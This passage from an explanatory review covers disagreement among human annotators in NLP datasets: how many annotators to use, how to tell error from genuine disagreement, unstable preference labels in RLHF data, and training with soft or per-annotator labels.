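A prescriptive project needs annotators who can learn the rule, and two or three trained people with an expert to settle disputes may be enough. In a descriptive project the annotators are a sample, so the managers have to decide which population the annotators should represent. Röttger and colleagues mention a project in which women journalists labelled harassment aimed at them. Using a hundred crowdworkers instead would have given a more precise estimate, but it would have been an estimate of crowdworkers' opinions rather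 than the journalists'.

The number of annotators determines how precise the estimate is. If a share $p$ of the population would choose a label, and $n$ randomly chosen people label the item, the standard error of the estimated share is:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error is the typical distance between the share in the sample and the share in the population. Suppose that 60% of people find a tweet hateful and 40% do not. With five annotators, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.24/5} = 0.22$, so estimates from 40% to 80% would be unremarkable. A majority vote of five gives the minority's answer if none, one or two of them find the tweet hateful. The probabilities of these outcomes are 0.010, 0.077 and 0.230, which add up to the 32% chance mentioned earlier.

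| Annotators per item | Standard error of the share | Chance that a majority vote gives the minority's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.28 | 35% |
| 5 | 0.22 | 32% |
| 25 | 0.10 | 15% |
| 100 | 0.05 | 2% (ties broken at random) |

Halving the error takes four times as many people. The usual three to five annotators are therefore far too few to measure how opinion divides on a single item, and a soft label of [0.6, 0.4] from five people is only a rough estimate. Röttger and colleagues say that a representative picture of each item takes dozens of annotators, if not hundreds. One project they cite collected toxicity labels from 641 people, but for only 15 texts. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) finds that 20 annotators are enough for the narrower purpose of estimating how polarised an item is and whether particular groups account for the polarisation, and that adding more brings little improvement.

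Collecting many labels per item is expensive. *DoDo Learning* (2023), a project on abuse of public figures, paid one set of annotators $0.33 per label. At that price, five labels on each of 1,000 tweets would cost $1,650, and a hundred labels on each would cost $33,000. The same $33,000 would buy five labels on each of 20,000 tweets. Expert time costs far more. Yasunaga and colleagues offered their experts $250 an hour.

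How to divide a budget between items and annotators depends on what the labels are for. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, used patterns of disagreement from real datasets to simulate tests that compare a good model with a deliberately degraded one. When they scored models by accuracy against the majority label, one annotator per item was often best, and with data on toxic comments, the test needed 2,500 labels to tell the models apart. When they compared the whole spread of human and model answers, 1,000 labels were enough, and the best result at that budget came from having 120 annotators label each of about eight comments. Eight comments may be enough in a simulation that draws every comment from the same distribution, but a real test set has to cover many topics and kinds of abuse. For scoring that compares the spread of answers, *Forest vs Tree* recommends more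 than ten annotators per item, which is easier to combine with a varied test set.

The number of ratings each item needs also depends on the purpose of the evaluation. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that system rankings were more stable with one rating per document than with two ratings per document on half as many documents. By contrast, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) concluded that a comparison based on average error needs at least 25 raters, even with 1,000 items.

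These calculations are all too optimistic if they treat every label as a separate person's opinion. One annotator usually labels many items, and a strict annotator is strict about all of them. If the same five people label every tweet, adding tweets will not make the panel more representative. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on the toxicity data, in which the same people had labelled batches of 20 comments. When the simulation ignored the batches, 500 labels seemed enough to separate two models by accuracy, but 2,500 were needed once it took them into account.

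### What to record about annotators

That correction is possible only if the dataset shows which labels came from the same person. Prabhakaran and colleagues describe four levels of release. Most dataset makers publish only the merged label, while some publish soft labels. Others publish each annotator's labels under an anonymous identifier, and a few add the annotators' social backgrounds or survey answers about their values and experience.

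Each level makes new analyses possible and increases the risk to annotators. *A View From Somewhere* (2023), a dataset of judgements about which faces look alike, gives each annotator's age, nationality, ancestry and gender identity, with their consent, and replaces their Mechanical Turk identifiers with random ones. Random identifiers offer little protection in a small panel. In a group of six, like the one that labelled HS-Brexit, a colleague might recognise someone from age and nationality alone, and could then see how that person labelled every tweet.

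Removing the link between annotators and their labels avoids this, but it can also prevent them from withdrawing their data later. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), a framework for documenting how annotators were chosen and treated, includes a question about whether they can do this. In one example they cannot, because the dataset's makers deliberately kept no record of who gave which answer.

Managers can also ask less intrusive questions. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) found that survey answers about people's online preferences were very useful for predicting their ratings, and such questions are easier to ask than, for example, ones about sexual orientation. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) argues that label variation goes beyond sociodemographic differences, and that collecting more information about annotators is sometimes irrelevant and may violate their privacy. Managers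 who only want to predict how opinion will divide may not need to record annotators' social backgrounds.

### When agreement stops rising

Agreement that stalls despite repeated revisions of the guidelines is one sign that a prescriptive project should have been descriptive. *Guidelines for the Creation of an Annotated Corpus* (2026) states the usual expectation that two rounds are normally enough and that kappa should reach at least 0.8. Subjective tasks rarely meet it. In *LazyReview* (2025), annotators looked for lazy reasoning in peer reviews, and kappa rose from 0.31 in the first round to 0.38 in the second and 0.52 in the third. It was still rising when the revisions stopped, so further work on the guidelines might have helped.

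Agreement can also stall for more ordinary reasons. While Pastor and Oostdijk developed their guidelines, alpha for three student annotators rose from 0.018 on the first set of tweets to 0.454 on the third, then fell to 0.310 on the fourth. They attributed the fall to Annotator 1, whose work deteriorated in streaks, especially towards the end of a set, as if from fatigue. They found these streaks by reading the arguments that annotators had written out. The agreement figures alone would have suggested that Annotator 2 was the problem, because Annotators 1 and 3 had a kappa of 0.746 on the fourth set, so most of the disagreement must have involved Annotator 2. With only 40 tweets in that set, a few labels could also have moved alpha considerably.

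Good agreement can also mislead if it depends more on a team's shared habits than on the written rule. Adding a new annotator is a simple way to test for this. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), three experienced annotators agreed on whether a text was stigmatising for 62% of items. Agreement fell when a newcomer joined two of them. The newcomer found stigma in 66.7% of items, against 30.0% and 24.7% for the other two. Either the guidelines had never stated the threshold that the experienced annotators shared, or the newcomer had misunderstood it.

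Some projects are too quick to rule out unclear guidelines as a cause of disagreement. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) describes a pilot on about 50 samples, a revision of the guidelines and then five annotators per item. It attributes the remaining disagreement to items that resist a single answer, because all five annotators gave different labels on only about 1% of items. But a rule with two plausible readings would split annotators into two groups, so all five would not give different labels. Even five annotators choosing at random among five labels would all differ on only 3.8% of items.

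Annotators may disagree because the list of labels is flawed. Rair, Goupil and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black-Box Labels*, examined a scheme that assigned each sentence in a sales document to one category, such as performance or user experience. They broke the categories into nine yes-or-no criteria and had five language models apply them to 4,699 sentences. Some criteria were vague. When at least one model marked a sentence as a "mandatory requirement", the models split three to two in 38% of cases, perhaps because nobody had specified whether this meant a legal, contractual or practical requirement. Other disagreements arose because categories overlapped. Of the sentences that fitted any category, 44.6% fitted more than one. That is a high estimate because one model's vote was enough to count, but five human experts also split most often between the two categories that overlapped most.

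A tighter definition can fix a vague criterion, but it will not help with a sentence that belongs in two categories. The managers must then set a rule for which category takes priority or let annotators choose both. If newcomers can apply the guidelines but careful annotators still disagree on the same items, the managers can either impose an answer, as the developer of an assistant may want to, or switch to a descriptive question. Switching requires new labels, because annotators who were applying a rule did not record their own opinions.

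The opposite mistake, asking for opinions when the project needed a rule, is harder to notice because researchers expect low agreement in a descriptive project. They may notice it only when they have to decide what the finished model should do with a post that 60% of annotators found hateful, and the labels contain no policy for deciding.

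## Separating annotator error from real disagreement

In any annotation project, some annotators will misclick or misread a sentence. A majority vote removes most of these mistakes, but a dataset that keeps every label also keeps the mistakes. Suppose five annotators label texts with obvious answers, and each independently slips 5% of the time. The majority will be wrong on only about 0.1% of the texts, but at least one annotator will dissent on about 23%, and treating every dissent as a difference in perspective would wrongly count all of those texts as contested.

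The strongest practical objection to perspectivism is that annotator error is hard to separate from real disagreement. Hidden check items, like those in ChaosNLI, catch careless annotators but not the occasional mistakes of careful ones, so researchers have looked for ways to test individual labels.

### Asking annotators to defend their labels

In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) asked annotators to explain their labels and later checked whether they still accepted those explanations. The four annotators were master's students in computational linguistics and one of the authors. They worked on 500 natural language inference items from ChaosNLI, each already labelled by a hundred crowdworkers. In the first round, they chose one or more labels per item and wrote a sentence explaining each choice, producing 1,933 explanations. At least a month later, they saw all the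 explanations for each item, without names, and judged whether each made sense for its label. This produced 7,732 judgements, including the annotators' judgements of their own explanations.

A label counts as an error if none of the annotators who gave it approved their own explanation in the second round. In one item, the premise is that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents, and the hypothesis is that they can cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose neutral because the premise gives no maximum price, and both later approved their explanations. One chose entailment with an explanation that mostly repeated the hypothesis, and all four annotators rejected it. The fourth chose contradiction because the premise mentions cents and not dollars, but later rejected this explanation. Entailment and contradiction therefore both count as errors, but only entailment is clearly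 a mistake, since two of the other annotators accepted the explanation for contradiction.

The annotators gave 878 labels, of which 129 (14.7%) were errors. These counts include each label only once per item, even if several people chose it. Removing the rejected labels raised alpha from 0.35 to 0.50 and lowered the average number of labels per item from 1.76 to 1.50. Mistakes therefore caused some of the disagreement, but much of it remained after the annotators had reconsidered. MNLI's original annotators had already disagreed on these items, so the figures may not hold for ordinary data.

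The second round does not isolate errors perfectly. Annotators read each other's explanations before judging their own, so some may have been persuaded by a better argument. Others may have rejected a clumsy explanation for a label they would still choose.

The error rate also depends heavily on how strict the annotators are with themselves, so four other people might have produced equally good labels but a very different error rate. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) fitted statistical models to the VariErr judgements. Their estimates imply that a typical annotator rejects about 7% of their own explanations, while one who is a standard deviation stricter rejects 21% and one who is a standard deviation more lenient rejects 2%. Strict judging is a more likely cause of these differences than careless labelling, because across all the judgements, rejection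 depended far more on who was judging an explanation (a standard deviation of 1.08 on the model's log-odds scale) than on who had written it (0.13).

In VariErr, the second round took each annotator about 15 hours, on top of 26 hours for the first. Weber-Genzel and colleagues therefore tested whether faster methods could find the same errors. Each method ranked the 878 labels from most to least suspicious. They scored the rankings by average precision, which is 100 if every error comes before every valid label.

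| Basis of the ranking | Average precision | Errors in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 14.7 | 14.7 |
| How hard a small model found each label to learn (Datamaps) | 22.8 | 23.7 |
| GPT-4's ratings of the explanations | 31.3 | 46 |
| Votes of the 100 ChaosNLI crowdworkers | 32.5 | 35 |
| Votes of the four annotators | 40.8 | 42 |
| The other annotators' judgements of the explanations | 46.5 | 47 |

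Even in the best of these rankings, more than half of the 100 most suspicious labels were valid, so deleting all 100 would have removed more valid labels than errors. Using Datamaps to order labels with equal votes raised average precision to 50.4.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues conclude from the table that a few trained experts find errors more reliably than a hundred crowdworkers. But the definition of an error favors the experts' votes. A label that three experts chose is an error only if all three reject their own explanations, while a label that one expert chose needs only one rejection. Labels with few expert votes are therefore more likely to count as errors.

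GPT-4 dates from 2023, and stronger models may do better. In *EVADE*, Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025) had four openly available models write explanations for every label and then grade those explanations. The best reached an average precision of 26.8, and the smaller models did little better than chance. No model can be expected to match the human flags perfectly, because the flags partly reflect how strict four people were.

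Zuo and colleagues also tested whether removing the labels that annotators had flagged as errors helped two small models predict how the ChaosNLI crowdworkers' votes would divide on other items. The predictions got worse, with their average divergence from the votes rising from about 0.17 to 0.25 (zero would be a perfect match). The annotators may have rejected readings that many crowdworkers hold. But removing labels also leaves more items with only one label, which teaches a model to be overconfident, and nobody had removed errors from the crowdworkers' own votes. The result therefore does not show whether the flagged labels were mistakes. The 2025 LeWiDi shared task used the labels from before validation (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025, *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*), so its systems had to predict some labels that the annotators themselves no longer defended.

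### Asking the same person twice

A simpler test is to give annotators the same items again after they have had time to forget them. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, did this after two weeks with 16 crowdworkers and 200 items, chosen because earlier annotators had disagreed about them. The tasks covered offensive language, sentiment, natural language inference, and whether an expression refers to something. On average, annotators repeated their own label 74.2% of the time and agreed with another annotator 66.7% of the time.

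Two people disagreed 33.3% of the time, and one person disagreed with their own earlier answer 25.8% of the time. On these items, comparing each person with themselves would produce roughly three quarters of the disagreement found between people. The difference of 7.5 percentage points comes from stable differences between people, though memory of the first round may have inflated it.

Abercrombie and colleagues had hoped to use the two rates to sort items. If people disagreed with each other but repeated their own labels, they expected the item to be subjective. If people also changed their own labels, they expected the item to be ambiguous or difficult, or the annotation to be poor. To check this, two researchers classified the items by reading them. The two barely agreed on two of the tasks (kappa was 0.02 and 0.11), and their classifications did not match the patterns in the labels. Abercrombie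 and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment failed to validate their scheme.

An annotator may change a label through inattention, or because the item has two good readings and the annotator notices a different one each time. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, describes a case where carelessness is an unlikely explanation. An expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven functions, such as "exchange" or "return", then repeated the task twice, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. The boundaries stayed fairly stable (kappas between 0.47 and 0.73), but the functions did not (kappas between 0.17 and 0.29). A careless reader would probably have moved the boundaries too, and the expert had designed the labels, so unfamiliarity can't explain the changes. This is only one reader, but the case shows why a project should not discard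 every annotator whose answers change.

### Looking for the cue behind each label

In a third approach, researchers read each label and look for something in the text that could have justified it, which requires no further work from the annotators. Yung, Ignatev and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition*, on a task where annotators say how two neighbouring pieces of text are related when no word such as "because" makes the relation explicit. Crowdworkers chose a connecting word that would fit between the two pieces, and each word stood for a relation. The researchers examined 300 labels, from three workers on 100 items.

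| Finding | Share of labels |
|---|---|
| Matches at least one other worker's label | 35% |
| Differs because the relation is ambiguous | 31% |
| Differs because of a complex sentence | 10% |
| Differs because a worker missed or ignored a subtle cue | 5% |
| Differs because of the task design | 8% |
| Annotation error | 11% |

In one item, a man lowers a window, and the next sentence mentions heavy rain and his annoyance at having no umbrella. One worker looked at the start of that sentence and read it as a concession (he opened the window even though it was raining). Another considered the whole sentence and took the events to be simultaneous. Both readings are defensible. The task design also caused disagreement, because some workers avoided the right relation when its connecting word sounded unnatural in the sentence.

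By this count, errors make up about a sixth of the labels that differed, but the share depends on which labels Yung and colleagues counted as errors. One of their examples of a complex sentence is a passage that contrasts two characters and continues with "After what happened". The word "after" apparently led a worker to label the relation as a sequence in time, which looks like a misreading. If all the labels in the complex-sentence category are misreadings, the share of errors rises to almost a third.

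The method also relies on a third party's judgement. Yung and colleagues counted a label as an error if they couldn't justify it, but the worker might have had a reason they didn't think of. A worker clicking at random can also choose a defensible label, and two workers who make the same mistake can appear to genuinely agree. Some workers chose "no relation" whenever they were unsure, which was a reasonable answer for some items. Yung and colleagues conclude that ambiguity may blur the boundary between error and variation in this task. The 11% is therefore a rough estimate that could be too high or too low.

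### Why one label per person is not enough

Chew and colleagues set out the underlying problem in a model borrowed from the study of surveys and psychological tests. An annotator's own reading of an item is the value that people share plus a personal deviation:

$$\mu_{ij} = \mu_j + \delta_{ij}$$

Here $\mu_j$ is the shared value of item $j$, and $\delta_{ij}$ is how far annotator $i$'s settled reading of that item differs from it. The label that the annotator gives on occasion $t$ adds error. For numerical ratings, a simplified version is:

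$$Y_{ijt} = \mu_j + \delta_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ijt}$$

The full model divides the error into parts due to the item's difficulty, the annotator's general habits, and temporary conditions such as tiredness. A further step turns these quantities into categories.

Suppose annotators rate how hateful a tweet is from 0 to 10, the average is 5, and one person gives it 8. The extra three points could be that person's opinion, an accident, or a mixture, such as a true opinion of 10 lowered two points by accident. Hiring more annotators gives a better estimate of the average, but it does not show how much of the difference is opinion and how much is accident, because each new person adds another unknown opinion and another unknown error. To separate the two, the project has to ask the same person to rate the tweet again.

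In this invented example, three annotators rate two tweets on three occasions.

| Annotator | Ratings of tweet A | Average | Ratings of tweet B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3, 1 | 2 | 2, 7, 6 | 5 |
| 2 | 5, 4, 6 | 5 | 5, 8, 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 8, 9, 7 | 8 | 8, 4, 3 | 5 |

After the first occasion, tweets A and B look identical, each with ratings of 2, 5 and 8. The later ratings show that the annotators have stable but different opinions of tweet A. Their personal deviations are −3, 0 and 3, and no rating is more than a point from that annotator's own average. For tweet B, the annotators' averages are the same, so the spread on the first day came entirely from unstable answers. In a real project, three ratings per person would give much rougher estimates.

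Having annotators label the same item again can't expose a mistake they make every time. Chew and colleagues give the example of someone without medical knowledge who twice marks a true statement about vitamin D deficiency and bone fractures as false. In the data, this looks exactly like a personal interpretation. Whether it is an error depends on whether the question has one right answer, which can't be decided from the labels alone.

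To help with that decision, Chew and colleagues propose a statistical test based on annotators' judgements of each other's labels. If a task has one shared truth, most of the variation in these judgements should come from differences in how hard the items are. If annotators have their own truths, the judgements should vary much more between labellers, and between particular pairs of labeller and judge, than between items. Chew and colleagues conclude that VariErr fits the second description better, but their results do not meet their own criterion. The variance was 0.94 for items, 0.23 for pairs and 0.02 for labellers. It was largest for judges, at 1.16, but this mainly shows that some people are stricter than others. Chew and colleagues also acknowledge that two annotators may keep agreeing because they had the same training or use the same shortcut.

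*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) offers a method for projects that can't go back to their annotators but know something about their backgrounds. It uses groups of annotators in place of repeated labels, and assumes that every item has one right label for each group, which members give whenever they are trying. The method treats a dissenting label as a minority group's view if most of its members give it, and as noise if only one does. In simulated data, its estimates of each annotator's reliability correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for an older method that assumes one right label for everybody.

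The simulated annotators followed the method's central assumption, so the test favours the method. *Who and What?* (2026) suggests that real annotators often depart from it, because much label variation may come from individual reactions to particular items that background characteristics alone do not explain. NUTMEG would discard such reactions as errors, even when sincere.

### Labels without an opinion behind them

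People also answer questions on which they have no view, so a label may not reflect any reading of the item. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in the position paper *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that this is common in the preference labels used to train assistants through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They draw on survey research going back to Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that the same people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly related. Survey researchers call an answer with no opinion behind it a non-attitude. In other cases, people construct a preference when asked, from whatever considerations come to mind, and might construct a different one the next day.

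Ghafouri and colleagues studied inconsistent scoring in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored AI assistants' responses. One annotator gave the same routine reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The researchers examined 44 cases in which someone's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences and 4 as failures of the task, such as not reading the response. Only one appeared to be a genuine but unsettled opinion.

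The researchers selected cases in which people had been inconsistent, so those proportions do not describe PRISM as a whole. They also classified cases partly by content, treating an inconsistent score for a greeting as a non-attitude because people have little to judge in a greeting. Some of the annotators may have been inattentive. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks, but someone who passes those checks can still be inattentive on a particular item.

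Preference pairs show similar instability. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. One answer in each pair was written with access to personal information about them, and the other was written without it. Ten of these people repeated some of their comparisons three days later and preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases (68%). The rate was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better, though with so few cases the difference could be due to chance. They were judging answers to their own questions, so they had more reason than most annotators to have a real preference.

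This weakens the claim that disagreement is signal, but does not refute it. A split still provides information about an item even if nobody has a settled view. If people divide evenly between two greetings, another group will probably do the same, and a developer can learn that neither greeting is clearly better. One person's changing answers can be informative too. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that someone who chooses response A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for it, which may be worth learning.

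Disagreement between annotators is evidence of a difference between people only if they would give the same answers again. The argument that merging labels silences minorities depends on this, because a majority vote does not override a dissenter's view if the dissenter had none and would have voted the other way three days later. Xu and colleagues' case for preserving variation because it embodies human values has the same limit. If each person labels each item only once, the dataset cannot show which disagreements are stable, so publishing unaggregated labels does not by itself establish that they represent different perspectives.

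Deleting the labels of inconsistent annotators is risky. Ghafouri and colleagues tried it with PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a request to an assistant is from 0 to 100. The more consistent half of the annotators gave ratings 13 points higher on average, and removing the inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. They infer that instability biases the data towards leniency. Part of the pattern may come from the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Filtering for consistency would then favour annotators who rate nearly everything as very harmful and remove people with more moderate views, even if those views were genuine.

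## Training models on labels that disagree

A developer who keeps every annotator's label still has to choose how to train a model on them. Some methods train the model only on how the labels for each item were divided. Others also train it on which annotator gave which label, which requires many more labels from each person.

### One tweet, three training methods

Suppose three annotators find a tweet offensive and two do not. A model outputs a probability $q$ that the tweet is offensive, a loss function converts $q$ into a penalty, and training adjusts the model to reduce that penalty. If the developer merges the votes into the majority label, "offensive", the penalty is $-\log q$. This keeps falling as $q$ approaches 1, so the model learns to be certain that the tweet is offensive, even though two of the five annotators disagreed. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that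 merging forces models to express false confidence about ambiguous cases.

The simplest alternative is to repeat the tweet once per label. *Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) traces this approach to a 2008 paper by Sheng and co-authors. The tweet enters the training set five times, three times as "offensive" and twice as "not offensive". The five penalties add up to $-3\log q - 2\log(1-q)$, which is smallest when $q$ is 0.6. This method needs no change to the model or the training software. But the training set becomes five times larger, and tweets with more labels have more influence on training.

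In soft-label training, the tweet appears once, with its soft label as the target. The usual penalty is the cross-entropy:

$$H(p, q) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log q_k$$

Here $K$ is the number of labels, $p_k$ is the share of annotators who chose label $k$, and $q_k$ is the probability that the model gives it. For the example tweet, the penalty is $-0.6\log q - 0.4\log(1-q)$. This is a fifth of the total penalty for the five copies, so both methods push the model towards the same answer.

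| Predicted probability of "offensive" | Penalty with the majority label | Penalty with the soft label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.85 |

Gheibi and Ghazizadeh prove that a third variant has the same average penalty. On each pass through the training data, the developer draws one of the five votes at random and uses it as the label, so the label is "offensive" 60% of the time.

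None of these variants records that D and E were the dissenters. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) keeps this information by giving a model one output per annotator. A shared part of the model converts the tweet into a list of 768 numbers, and a small separate layer for each annotator turns those numbers into a predicted label. For the example tweet, training pushes the outputs for A, B and C towards "offensive" and those for D and E towards "not offensive". The outputs for annotators who did not label the tweet play no part in training on it. All five labels also adjust the shared part, so each annotator's output uses what the model has learned from the other annotators' labels. For a new tweet, every output predicts a label, and the developer can report the split or take a majority vote.

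### Separate models and chosen juries

A developer could instead train a separate model for each annotator. Davani and colleagues tried both designs on the Gab Hate Corpus, in which 18 annotators labelled 27,665 social media posts, with about three labels per post. They used F1 to measure how well each design predicted the majority label. F1 is scored here out of 100 and falls if a model misses hateful posts or flags harmless ones. The separate models scored 53.5, below the 57.3 scored by an ordinary model trained on majority labels, because each learned only from the posts its own annotator labelled. The shared model scored 59.5 and took 22 minutes to train, compared with 158 minutes for the separate models.

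Even the shared model needs plenty of labels from each person. On an emotion dataset with 82 annotators, it did better than the ordinary model on only two of six emotions. Some annotators had never marked a given emotion as present in the training data, so there were no positive examples for training the model's outputs for those annotators on that emotion. After Davani and colleagues dropped 29 people with few labels, the shared model did better on four of the six, though the ranges of scores still overlapped.

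Training one model per group of annotators, which worked well in Akhtar and colleagues' early experiments, is a compromise between training on majority votes and training one model per annotator. With HS-Brexit, for example, one model could learn from the three Muslim immigrants and another from the control group. A group model needs fewer labels from each annotator than an individual model does, but a majority vote within the group hides any disagreement there. Groups don't have to be based on social background. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups annotators who tend to agree, and reports better results than either majority-vote models or models of individual annotators, while using fewer resources for training than the individual models.

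Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, let the model's user decide whose votes count. Their data contain 107,620 comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people from a pool of 17,280. The method has three steps:

1. A model learns to predict any annotator's rating of a comment from the text, the annotator's identity and the groups to which the annotator belongs.
2. The user specifies a jury, such as six men and six women divided evenly between four racial groups.
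3. The system draws many juries that fit the description, predicts every juror's rating, averages the ratings within each jury and reports the median jury's result.

The system can also report how often other juries of the same make-up would have reached a different verdict, and find the smallest change of jurors that would reverse the verdict. This requires background information on every annotator and enough annotators in each group to fill that group's seats on the jury.

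Gordon and colleagues tested how well models predicted individual annotators' ratings. An ordinary model that made the same prediction for every annotator was off by 0.90 points on average. The average error was 0.81 for a model given only the annotators' groups and 0.61 for one also given their individual identities. The improvement was largest for Black annotators, for whom the average error fell from 1.12 to 0.65.

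The researchers then asked moderators of online communities to design juries. In the 16 juries they analysed, the share of non-white members was 2.9 times that among the dataset's annotators, and 14% of the resulting classifications differed from the ordinary model's. Some of these differences may have come from using a different model rather than from the choice of jurors, and they don't show that the juries' classifications were better. The method makes the choice of jurors visible and easy to revise, but the user still needs a reason for choosing one jury over another. The jurors never see the comment, so a verdict is only a prediction of how they would have voted.

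### Accuracy and the spread of answers

Early evidence for keeping disagreement was mixed. Jamison and Gurevych (2015) found that repeated labelling did no better than gold or merged labels when they scored models on single correct answers. *Learning from Disagreement* (Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues, 2021) compared methods much more broadly, on four language tasks and two image collections. Where each item had many labels from good annotators, soft labels produced better models than merged or gold labels, whether the test used single answers or the spread of human answers. On the other datasets, combining gold and soft labels generally predicted single answers best.

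*Beyond Black & White* (2021) describes a model that combines gold and soft labels by predicting the gold label as its main task and the soft label as a side task. This may help because the two labels can contain different information. For example, Uma and colleagues show a photograph with the gold label "street" that every annotator had labelled "inside city". They also found that the choice of test strongly affected which training method performed best. None of their six datasets concerned hate speech or offensiveness, where perspectivists make their strongest case.

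Gheibi and Ghazizadeh's experiment separates the two kinds of gain more clearly. They trained the same image classifier in several ways on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs with many human labels each. The loss in the table is the average cross-entropy between the model's predictions and the human votes, so lower is better. The last column shows how closely the model's uncertainty about each photograph followed people's disagreement about it, where 1 is a perfect match.

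| Training method | Accuracy | Loss against the votes | Match with disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 85.7% | 0.728 | 0.29 |
| Label smoothing | 85.9% | 0.626 | 0.21 |
| Mixup | 88.2% | 0.553 | 0.25 |
| Soft labels | 86.9% | 0.510 | 0.39 |
| One random vote per pass | 87.0% | 0.505 | 0.39 |

Soft labels raised accuracy by only about one percentage point but cut the loss by 30%. Label smoothing, which makes every target slightly less certain, achieved almost half of that reduction in loss, and mixup, which trains the model on blends of two images and their labels, achieved about 80% of it. Neither of these standard techniques is designed to teach a model which photographs people disagree about, so much of the reduction seems to come from making the model's predictions less confident in general. But both techniques did worse than majority labels in the last column, so the model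 needed the votes to learn where people disagree.

Five votes per photograph were enough to reduce the loss well below the 0.728 of majority-label training, to 0.586 with soft labels and 0.560 with random votes. A model can average out some of the error in five-person soft labels over thousands of similar items.

Soft labels appear to improve accuracy more on ambiguous material. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026), they raised accuracy by 4.0 to 7.1 percentage points on a dataset of hard and ambiguous images, beyond the gain from correcting the images' majority labels. They raised it far less on clear images.

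For text, the clearest benefit is also in predicting disagreement. Davani and colleagues' shared model predicts each annotator's label, and the split between those predictions matched real disagreement better than an ordinary model's confidence did. But they also trained a simpler model to predict only the amount of disagreement, and it did about as well, with a correlation of 0.47. A developer who wants to know which posts will divide people may not need a prediction for every annotator.

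### Overconfidence on HateXplain

Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, tested three of these methods on HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts, each labelled by three crowdworkers as hate speech, offensive or normal. They trained the same small language model on majority labels, on soft labels, and with a separate output for each of 106 annotators. For the third method, they averaged the outputs' predictions. Confidence in the last row is the probability a model gave its wrong answers on posts where annotators split between "hate speech" and "offensive".

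| Result | Majority label | Soft label | One output per annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all posts | 69.1% | 69.1% | 68.8% |
| Accuracy, unanimous posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy, disputed posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Confidence when wrong | 0.710 | 0.648 | 0.495 |

Muhumuza and colleagues emphasise the gap of 22 to 28 points between unanimous and disputed posts. Since no training method closed it, they conclude that the problem must be addressed before training, for example by replacing the labels with a graded scale of harm or recruiting annotators from the communities that posts target.

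The gap is weak evidence for that conclusion, because predictions were scored against the majority label. One of the three annotators, picked at random and scored the same way, would be right on every unanimous post and on two thirds of those that split two to one, a gap of 33 points. Any model that reproduces human judgement would also show a gap, because this test counts a prediction of the minority's answer as an error, as Basile objected.

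The overconfidence is more serious. When a model is wrong about a post that split two to one, at most one annotator in three chose its answer, so a confidence of 0.71 is much too high. A platform that sends only uncertain cases to human moderators would miss many of these posts. Soft labels reduced the problem slightly without lowering accuracy. The per-annotator model reduced it further, but averaging 106 outputs tends to make any prediction less extreme, and this model was also worse at the task. On disputed posts with "offensive" as the majority label, its accuracy was 24.5%, compared with 45.4% for the majority-label model. Some of its outputs were trained on as few as 50 posts.

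### How little demographics predict

If labels express the perspectives of social groups, knowing an annotator's group should help a model predict that annotator's labels. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* tests this on toxicity labels from 5,002 people. The researchers took a shared model with one output per annotator and added a layer for each gender, age, education or sexual orientation group. As a control, they assigned annotators to groups at random. Models with the real groups did not perform significantly better than models with random groups or no groups. For women's labels, F1 was 62.2 without groups, 62.3 with real groups and 62.4 with random ones.

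The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring how one person will behave from their group's average. Suppose that 60% of women and 40% of men would call a tweet offensive. Despite this wide gap, someone who guessed each person's label from gender alone would be wrong 40% of the time.

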